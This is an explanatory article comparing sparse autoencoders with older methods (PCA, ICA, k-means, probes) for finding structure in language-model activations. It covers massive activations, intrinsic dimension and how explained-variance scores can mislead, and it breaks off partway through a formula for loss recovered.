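# Measuring structure in language model embedding spaces, and what sparse autoencoders add to older methods

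## What is being asked, and which methods are compared?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes every word it writes from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rebuilds each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns from a large set it has learned. Interest in SAEs grew quickly after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extracted many interpretable patterns from a one-layer model (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). Statisticians had simpler methods for finding patterns in lists of numbers long before then, and several of these also work on language models. Researchers still disagree about how much SAEs add to them.

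Joseph Bloom raised this problem in 2024, in the comments on *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, a LessWrong forum post. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers browse and test what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have learned, and Bloom was helping to direct it. In the post, the team said it was "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs but that the science was far from settled. A reader suggested that SAEs might reveal structure in the data and not in the network, and asked how anyone would notice. Bloom replied in part that the embedding space of language models is "highly structured already" and that, without good metrics, it was hard to say how precisely SAEs capture "marginal" structure beyond that found by existing methods. He said someone would first have to quantify what "structure" means.

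At the time, Bloom was an independent researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. He later co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. His MATS profile, *Joseph Bloom*, now lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute and as author of SAE Lens, a software package for SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), with Bloom among its five lead authors, supplied some of the missing metrics. It assembled eight tests and applied them to more than 200 SAEs, which made SAEs much easier to compare with one another. The comparison with older methods remained open, and simpler methods did better on several of the eight tests.

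### Activations, directions and two kinds of embedding space

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in the token embedding table, where each row is the vector (a list of numbers) for one token in the model's vocabulary. The table has 50,257 rows in OpenAI's GPT-2, 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 248,320 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*). The vector then passes through the model's layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer takes this running vector as input and adds its own result to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and they call the vector for one token at one layer an activation. An activation in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

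"Embedding space" can mean the rows of the embedding table or the space of activations. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same number of dimensions. The row for "bank" is the same in every sentence, but the activation at "bank" a few layers later also depends on the words before it. Most SAEs work on activations, so "embedding space" here means the space of activations.

A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length one. To measure an activation $x$ along it, we multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add the products. The result, written $v \cdot x$, is large when $x$ points the same way as $v$. Liu and Han found a direction in the sixth layer of GPT-2 along which the measurement stays close to zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. In a sentence about a trip to the bank, it rises around "bank" and is still high near "deposit", "check",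 "withdraw" and "cash". The direction seems to track a financial context rather than one particular word. Analysts would like a list of such directions, and the methods differ mainly in how they produce it.

### The older methods

The simplest method is to study individual neurons, which are the model's own coordinates. A neuron is one number in a layer's output vector. The analyst collects the texts on which that number is high and looks for what they share. This requires no fitting, and a layer has as many neurons as its output vector has dimensions.

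Principal component analysis (PCA) finds new axes for the activations. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that if both halves of an autoencoder are linear, PCA gives the smallest possible reconstruction error for a given number of axes. An SAE can therefore improve on PCA only by being nonlinear, that is, by using different directions for different activations.

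Independent component analysis (ICA) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then rotates the axes until the distribution of values along each one is as far from a bell curve as possible. The reasoning is that a mixture of many unrelated influences tends towards a bell curve, while a direction tied to one concept has values near zero on most tokens and large values on a few. Liu and Han report that the directions in public SAEs are much further from a bell curve than random directions are, although SAE training does not optimize for this. ICA optimizes for it directly, but finds no more directions than the activations have dimensions.

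In k-means clustering, the analyst chooses the number of centres, $k$. The procedure assigns each activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then describes each activation only by its group number and uses that group's centre as an approximation of it.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on labeled activations. Given texts marked as happy or not happy, training finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the activation $x$ comes from a happy text. A probe is the only one of the five methods that needs labels, and it can find only concepts that somebody has already named.

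### The superposition hypothesis

Enthusiasm for SAEs rests on a conjecture about how models store concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with only a few } a_j \neq 0.$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $a_j$ is the strength with which the feature is present, and $M$ may be far larger than the number of dimensions $d$. Peng and colleagues justify the assumption that few weights are non-zero by pointing out that all the text on the internet covers a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence contains only a handful.

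If the equation holds, neurons must mix concepts. The reading of neuron $i$ is $\sum_j a_j f_{j,i}$, where $f_{j,i}$ is the $i$-th number in the direction $f_j$. With more features than dimensions, the features cannot each have an axis to themselves, and any neuron will respond to several of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. PCA runs into a related difficulty. When features occur independently of one another, the variance along a direction $v$ is

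$$\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,(f_j \cdot v)^2,$$

a total pooled over all features. The direction that makes this total largest is usually a compromise between many features and coincides with none. The later components must also stand at right angles to the earlier ones, which the $f_j$ have no reason to do.

Suppose a two-dimensional space represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart, and one feature is present at a time, with strength 1 and each equally often. Along the first feature's direction, the three features have coordinates 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Along the perpendicular axis, they have coordinates 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so both axes mix features. PCA cannot separate the features, because the variance is equal in every direction and any two perpendicular axes are equally valid principal components. ICA can find at most two axes for the three features. Clustering works here with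 three centres, but only because each feature always appears alone and at full strength. If features combine freely, k-means needs a separate centre for every combination.

Even if true, the hypothesis is incomplete, because the equation doesn't specify how the $f_j$ are arranged relative to one another. The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this arrangement contains rich structure that needs explaining.

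### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the $a_j$ and $f_j$ from activations alone, without labels. It has two parts. The encoder computes one number for each of $M$ units, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activation:

$$h = \sigma(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D.$$

The SAE's units are called latents. Row $j$ of the matrix $W_E$ determines what latent $j$ responds to, and column $j$ of $W_D$ is the direction it contributes. The columns of $W_D$ form the dictionary. The offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned along with the matrices. The activation rule $\sigma$ sets most of the numbers in $h$ to zero. A latent is part of the SAE and may not match anything in the model, but many papers use "feature" both for the latent and for what it might match. Bloom, in *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, recommends keeping "feature" for the property of the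 input that the model represents and "latent" for the internal representation.

In the three-spoke case, one perfect SAE uses the three feature directions as both the rows of $W_E$ and the columns of $W_D$, with both offsets at zero. When the first feature is present, the encoder's raw scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, so the decoder returns exactly the first direction. Removing the negative scores for the two absent features allows three directions to share two dimensions.

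Real SAEs have to learn their matrices, and the designs differ in how they keep $h$ sparse. The original one combines ReLU with a penalty on the total size of the latents' values, the L1 norm. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ buys more zeros at the price of a worse reconstruction. The columns of $W_D$ have to keep a fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink $h$, stretch the columns to compensate and escape the penalty. The L1 term also has an awkward side effect. Suppose two features at right angles always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, while one latent pointing along their sum incurs only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$ and reconstructs the activation just as well. Bloom conceded as much in his 2024 comment: given the L1 penalty, he thought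 it reasonable to suspect that SAEs learn combinations of the true features.

A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest raw scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst fixes the sparsity in advance. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_j$. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. Its usual penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), each architecture has a built-in assumption about how the model arranges its features, and this assumption affects which features the SAE can detect.

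Dictionary size, $M$, is the number of latents in an SAE, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the largest dictionary had about 28 latents per dimension. L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000, although earlier work had found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues also note that an infinitely large dictionary with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing, because it would simply list the activations themselves.

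| Method | Needs labels | Directions available in $d$ dimensions | Numbers used to describe one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | No | $d$ | Up to $d$ |
| PCA | No | At most $d$ | One per component kept |
| ICA | No | At most $d$ | One per component kept |
| k-means | No | Any number of centres | One group number |
| Probes | Yes | One per labelled concept | One per concept |
| SAE | No | Any number, usually several times $d$ | L0, often 20 to 200 |

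### Marginal structure

Bloom left "marginal" undefined. One workable definition is the gain of an SAE over the best existing method, on a stated score and at an equal budget. For a score $S$ on which higher is better, a set of competing methods $m$ and a budget $B$,

$$\Delta = S(\text{SAE}, B) - \max_{m} S(m, B).$$

The result can be negative, and for a given SAE it depends on the score, the competitors and the budget.

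The choice of score can drastically change how much an SAE appears to add to older methods. One common score is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But a few enormous values in this model place about 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1), so the SAEs' gain over PC1 alone is less than a tenth of a percentage point. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the calculation, the same SAEs explained 67% of the remaining variance, of which PC1 by definition explains none. The SAEs' gain over PC1 is therefore negligible or large depending on whether the score includes PC1. A high score also means little without a null model, which is data or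 a network from which researchers have removed the structure in question.

An SAE's measured advantage can depend on which version of a competing method it is compared with. Delisle and Tan also compared SAEs with two forms of PCA, using 64 coefficients per activation and again leaving out PC1. Standard PCA uses the same 64 components for every activation, while adaptive PCA picks the 64 most useful components for each one. The SAEs beat both, though they still left between 12% and 33% of the variance unexplained, depending on the model. Adaptive PCA always reconstructs at least as well as standard PCA, so an SAE's gain over it cannot be larger and may be much smaller. Any difference between the two gains comes from choosing components separately for each activation, which does not require a learned dictionary. Peng and colleagues observe that the large evaluations in which SAEs lose to simple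 baselines start with a concept that somebody has specified. When the task is to find concepts that nobody has thought of, there are no labels for training a probe, so the strongest competitor is unavailable.

The methods should also be compared at an equal budget, but it is not obvious what should be equal. In the three-spoke case, an SAE with one active latent makes no error, while one principal component leaves half the variance unexplained. With two numbers per activation, PCA makes no error either, and it stores only two directions while the SAE stores three. On real models, the ranking can reverse as the budget grows. Liu and Han set to zero the $N$ components most closely tied to one class of text, such as world news, and measured whether this damaged a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. On all three of their models, ICA beat public SAEs when $N$ was small or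 moderate. At larger $N$, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes beat it, probably because a large dictionary has many more relevant latents to remove, while the same $N$ uses up much of the compact ICA basis. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings, so the exact $N$ at which the SAEs catch up deserves little weight.

The methods differ most in how much data and compute they use for training. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, they cite 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, and more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Most published comparisons match the number of active coefficients but not the training data or compute, which favours the SAE.

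## How structured is the embedding space before any sparse autoencoder is trained?

Researchers found considerable structure in language models' vectors before anyone trained an SAE on them, using little more than averages, distances and principal components. Some of this structure is strong enough to obscure everything else in the space, while some appears only when the analyst selects the right dozen words.

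### Word vectors

The best-known early examples come from word embedding models such as word2vec (2013). These models have no layers and give each word a single vector regardless of context. They learn the vectors from how often words occur near one another. In such a model, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same vector as the step from "woman" to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram.

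Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive patterns of this sort from a single table of statistics. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, the word vectors encode the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

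whose entries are positive for pairs that appear together more often than chance. Suppose that two independent attributes, sex and royalty, govern which words occur together. The logarithm turns the product of their effects into a sum. Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" then cancels everything to do with sex and leaves only the effect of royalty. Subtracting "woman" from "queen" leaves the same thing.

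This explanation requires attributes to have discrete values and be only weakly correlated, so analogies should fail for attributes such as time and place, which vary continuously. Activations, which depend on context, have some large-scale structure of their own.

### Anisotropy

Activations point in some directions more than others, which researchers call anisotropy. They often measure it with cosine similarity, the dot product $v \cdot w$ after both vectors are scaled to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

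In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the last-token activations of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in three models of that width. The average cosine was around 0.2 (an angle of about 78 degrees) in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 (about 37 degrees) in Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little from layer to layer. Activations are often described as crowding into a narrow cone, which fits Pythia much better than the other two models.

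Much of this similarity comes from a shared offset. Over a large sample, the average cosine equals the squared length of the average unit vector. So in Pythia, a single vector common to all prompts accounts for about 80% of the squared length of the activations after they are rescaled to unit length. Subtracting the average vector removes this offset.

A few coordinates alone can also produce high cosines. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between activations, and Delisle and Tan say PC1 plays a similar role in SAE scores. For example, if two unrelated vectors have 768 entries, all randomly 1 or −1 except for one coordinate that is 100 in both, their cosine is about 10,000 / 10,767, or 0.93. If these vectors represented two texts, their cosine would mostly reflect that one coordinate, not whether the texts had similar meanings.

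### Massive activations

Real models contain more extreme values than the 100 in this example. Massive activations are enormous values that appear in a few coordinates on a few tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and locates them in coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of GPT-2.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where these values come from. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Qwen3-8B has 72 of these blocks. Block 14 writes the massive values into the residual stream, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The values persist in between because the other blocks typically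 add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates.

The feed-forward blocks in these models multiply two linear readings of their input. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that for an affected coordinate $k$ this product is close to

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2,$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the rescaled input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is very large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$. They therefore spike together and in almost fixed proportions whenever a token's vector lines up with $s$, which few tokens' vectors do.

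The token with the massive activation is often the first in the text, and it usually becomes an attention sink as well, meaning that many attention heads give it most of their weight although it carries little meaning. A head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can put its weight on a token from which it copies almost nothing. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deleted what the first feed-forward block of Llama-3-8B adds to the beginning-of-sequence token. The massive activation disappeared, and the share of heads using that token as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. The timing is also consistent with this link, since *Transient Reserves* reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

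However, Sun and colleagues could suppress either phenomenon without the other by changing the architecture or the training, and the models predicted text no worse. The dependence in Llama-3-8B therefore seems to come from how most current models normalise their activations. If so, the largest pattern in the embedding space is partly a side effect of model design and provides little information about the text.

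The first token's activation is also very large. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the total squared length of all the other activations in the passage. The squared components of all the activations along the first token's direction add up to at least $M$, so the strongest direction in the passage holds at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. If the first of 128 tokens has length 100 and the rest have length 1, that share is at least 98.7%. Subtracting the average activation barely reduces it, because only one token in 128 has the large value.

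Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They then recomputed the share for some of these models without the first position of each passage:

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
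| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, one token per passage accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance. In Gemma, PC1's share of the variance falls to 15% once all special tokens are removed. Pythia and Qwen-2.5 evidently have massive activations at other positions too, but these may still be few. When Delisle and Tan discarded the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme lengths in the related Qwen3-8B-Base, about one token per passage, PC1's share at one layer dropped from 99.7% to 2.9%. PC1's share also varies with depth, from about 93% in the middle of Pythia-1.4B to 11% at its final layer, as one would expect if late blocks cancel the massive values.

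The variance is still uneven after the extreme tokens are removed. GPT-2's first component holds 3.9% of it, about thirty times the 0.13% that each of the 768 dimensions would hold if the variance were spread equally.

### Intrinsic dimension

A cloud of points can occupy a space of thousands of dimensions and still be locally thin, like a sheet of paper crumpled in a room. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move from one point while staying in the cloud. The usual estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Call their ratio $\mu$. If the points are evenly dense around each location, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, and therefore

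$$\Pr(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than 10% further away than its nearest in 91% of cases, compared with 15% in 20 dimensions.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are far below the width of the activations. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found intrinsic dimensions on the order of 10 in five models with 4,096-dimensional activations. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found peaks of 19 to 22 in six smaller models with widths from 768 to 2,048, but used only about 1,800 vectors per layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites a 2023 result in the same range, in which the estimate for OPT models hardly changed as the width grew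 from 1,024 to 4,096.

Researchers agree less about how intrinsic dimension changes across layers. Cheng and colleagues found that it peaks in the middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It also reports higher values for longer inputs, and for sentences with nested clauses than for sentences joining the same clauses with "and". In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle-to-deep layers and then gradually declines. But in *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), it falls with depth in five of seven models, while effective rank, a measure of how evenly the activations spread over linear directions, rises.

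Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of points. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of many short sequences, and shuffling the words lowered the estimated intrinsic dimension. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, used all 1,024 tokens of one prompt, and shuffling raised it. A statement about a layer's intrinsic dimension is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which set of points was measured.

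Schulte and Rügamer raise a more serious objection. They prove that a layer built from the usual components cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension of its input, yet the estimates increase, most clearly in the early layers. For language models the true dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary yields only separate points. The estimators also give values that are far too low when the true dimension is high. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise because near and far neighbours all move away by similar amounts in early layers, which pushes the ratio $\mu$ towards one. Across layers, the estimates closely follow the entropy of the activations' variance, which measures how evenly that variance is spread over linear directions.

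Their theorem concerns vanishingly small neighbourhoods, while the published estimates describe the spacing of a few thousand points. The number can rise at that coarser scale. The estimates therefore still describe spacing, but a value of 20 does not mean that 20 coordinates are enough to rebuild an activation. Even the 64 principal components in Delisle and Tan's comparison left a sizeable share of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The cloud of activations might have few dimensions in any one region but extend in different directions in different regions, which would leave structure for an SAE to find. The estimates might also be too low.

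### Concepts as directions and as curves

Many concepts correspond to a shift in one direction. Suppose that activations from true statements differ from those of false statements by a fixed vector $\delta$, plus variation unrelated to truth. The difference between the two group averages recovers $\delta$. A probe trained to separate the groups usually finds a different direction, close to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each group, because it gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. A successful probe shows that a concept can be read linearly from the activations, but the probe's weights need not point in the direction of the shift.

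Linear probes can recover quantities too. Earlier work used them to recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from the activations of large language models. Building on this work, Karkada and colleagues found that a linear probe can also recover the year from simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The vectors for successive years trace a rippled curve rather than a straight line, and the probe becomes more precise as it uses more of the components that make up the ripples.

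Language models represent other concepts as circles. The days of the week form one and the months of the year form another, each in calendar order. No single direction can represent this order, because different points on a circle can have the same value along any one axis. A probe for "how late in the year" would have to put December far from January, although the two are neighbours on the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reproduces a further case, in which a language model represents celestial objects on a sphere.

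It is unclear how common such shapes are. The researchers who first reported the weekday circle searched about 2,000 groups of related directions in the model Mistral 7B, and only the weekdays and months clearly stood out. They inspected flat plots by eye, so they could easily have missed shapes that need more than two or three dimensions.

### Clusters and spikes

Mabrok plotted the final-layer activations of GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1B with UMAP, a method that projects points into two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The activations formed clusters that matched semantic or grammatical categories, whereas the input vectors at layer 0 formed a diffuse cloud. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the plots alone are weak evidence.

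In the same study, Mabrok computed the margin between the scores of the model's two most likely next tokens at every position, which gives a better idea of how separate the clusters are. Positions with a large margin lay inside clusters, and those with a small margin lay between them. Across the six models, 40% to 51% of positions had a margin below 0.5, which means that the top token was less than 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. Nearly half of the activations are therefore close to a border, and the clusters seem to blend into one another rather than form separate groups.

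Activations can also be "spiky", meaning that their values along some directions are near zero on most tokens and large on a few. Liu and Han's financial direction in GPT-2 is one example, and massive activations are the extreme case. Unlike clusters, spikes can combine freely, so one token can have large values along both a financial direction and a past-tense direction.

### Why training produces this order

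Some of this follows from the task. A language model assigns token $t$ a probability proportional to $\exp(w_t \cdot h + b_t)$, where $h$ is the final activation and $w_t$ and $b_t$ are learned for each token. Consider two contexts with the same likely continuations, such as "She poured the tea into her" and "He poured the coffee into his". If their final activations $h$ and $h'$ give exactly the same probabilities, then

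$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot (h - h') = 0 \quad \text{for every pair of tokens } t, s.$$

With 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, the differences $w_t - w_s$ will normally span the space, so the equation holds only if $h = h'$. Training for accurate prediction therefore gives contexts with similar continuations similar embeddings. The argument strictly applies only to the last step of the model, which may be why the clusters are clearest there.

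The text supplies the rest. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so March and May are related in about the same way as August and October. The block of the matrix $M$ for the twelve months then has the same row repeated, shifted one place each time. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines. The strongest pair assigns month $j$ the coordinates

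$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi j}{12}\right),$$

which are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Further pairs go round twice, three times and so on, and add the ripples. Their size depends on how quickly the association between months fades. If it fades over about half a year, the formula gives the second pair roughly 27% of the variance of the first. Years have no wrap-around, so the same reasoning produces an open curve. Storan and colleagues extend the proof to other symmetries, including the sphere.

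Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence that mentions two months and retrained the word vectors. At moderate vector sizes, the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the season, whose links with individual months are enough to restore the order. The proofs apply to word embedding models. For large language models, the evidence is that the measured shapes closely match the predicted ones. This is suggestive, but a transformer could produce the same circle in another way. Controls are needed to determine how much of the order comes from the text and how much from the trained network.

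### What means and covariances leave over

PCA uses only the average and covariance matrix of a cloud of activations. The covariance matrix records how much the cloud varies in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Random points drawn from a multidimensional bell curve with the same average and covariance have no other structure, yet PCA gives the same components for them as for the real activations. PCA therefore cannot detect any other differences between the two, and an SAE could add something by finding them.

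| Observation | In the mean or covariance | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Anisotropy | The shared offset | Little |
| Massive activations | The direction of PC1 and its share of variance | That often under 1% of tokens produce them |
| Intrinsic dimension | Probably most of the change across layers | Any bending of the cloud from place to place |
| Concept directions | The shift between two groups, given labels | Which groups exist, without labels |
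| Circles of months and weekdays | The plane of the circle, once someone selects the words | The empty middle and the order around the ring |
| Clusters | The variance that their separation adds | The gaps and the number of clusters |
| Spikes | Their variance | That they are rare |

The last row matters most for SAEs. Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens and moves the activation by 10 units along some direction. The variance along that direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 10^2$, or about 1. A direction on which every token has a small random value can have the same variance, and PCA would then rank the two equally. An SAE with a latent for the concept can exploit the fact that describing the first direction takes a number on only 1% of tokens, while the second takes one on every token. If the concept moves the activation by only 1 unit, its variance falls to about 0.01, and PCA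 will probably place it among the late components even though the concept is just as distinct in the text.

ICA can exploit spikes too, and k-means can exploit clusters, so structure that PCA misses is not automatically a gain for SAEs.

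## How can structure be expressed as a number?

Researchers have several formulas for expressing part of this structure as a number. Some measure a property of the activations themselves, such as how many directions they vary in, while others measure how well a method reconstructs the activations.

### Explained variance

Explained variance is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

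$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $x_n$ is the activation at token $n$, $\hat{x}_n$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. FVU is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a method that returns the average every time. The formula applies to anything that outputs a reconstruction, so it can compare SAEs with PCA and k-means. But a method that simply copies its input also gets a perfect score, so the number means little without a limit such as L0. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

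FVU also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Delisle and Tan worked out how misleading this becomes when PC1 dominates. Let $v_1$ be the direction of PC1 and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. By Pythagoras, the squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = (v_1 \cdot e)^2 + \lVert e_\perp \rVert^2.$$

The variance splits in the same way. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

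$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_\perp,$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_1$ is the unexplained fraction along PC1 and $\mathrm{FVU}_\perp$ is the unexplained fraction in all other directions together. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_\perp \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1}.$$

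Delisle and Tan call $1/(1-w_1)$ the dominance factor. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the FVU is 0.00037. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, which is how 99.96% explained variance can hide 33.0% unexplained outside PC1. The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured value on all the models they checked, including these five:

| Model | PC1 share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
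|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891.5 |

On ordinary FVU, the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B are the best of the five. Outside PC1 they are the worst.

Large improvements can go unnoticed for the same reason. Delisle and Tan retrained the Qwen SAEs with PC1 removed from the input and added it back afterwards. Explained variance rose by only about 0.01 percentage points, but the fraction of variance outside PC1 that was left unexplained fell from 33.0% to 21.8%. Replacing the real activation with the reconstruction also damaged the model's predictions 44% less than before.

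Rescaling the activations changes the score too. OpenAI's public SAEs for GPT-2 centre each activation and scale it to a standard size before encoding it. Delisle and Tan found that one of these SAEs had an FVU outside PC1 that was 10.9 times its total FVU on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the rescaled ones. Neither scale is obviously right, since the next layer receives the activations at their original sizes, while rescaling gives ordinary tokens more weight in the score.

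### A second definition of explained variance

The formula above adds up the errors of all tokens before dividing. Some software divides first and then averages over the $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

The two formulas can differ greatly when there are massive activations. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance of 2 from the average and a squared error of 0.6, while one extreme token has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 1. The pooled formula gives an explained variance of 99.4%, and the per-token formula gives 70%. The per-token score is more informative in this case because it describes the 99 ordinary tokens. But a token very close to the average has a denominator near zero, so its ratio can outweigh all the others. The per-token score is also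 not a fraction of the variance, despite its name.

Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research reported on LessWrong that SAE Lens and SAEBench used the per-token formula. He found the difference by accident after comparing pooled scores for k-means with per-token scores for SAEs. In that comparison, only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched k-means. When the same formula was used for both, ordinary SAEs did about as well as k-means and better SAEs beat it. Across a range of SAEs, scores from the two formulas were roughly proportional, but the ratio between them varied by layer. Either formula therefore works for ranking SAEs at a single layer, but mixing the two can reverse a conclusion.

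Forgetting to subtract the average activation is a smaller mistake with a similar effect. The denominator then includes the squared length of that average, and any method can reproduce the average with a constant. In Heimersheim's logs for layer 4 of Pythia-70M, correcting the mistake lowered one k-means score from 80.4% to 72.0%.

### Loss recovered

An alternative to measuring distances is to test how much the reconstruction damages the model. Loss recovered, one of the tests in SAEBench, is

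$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

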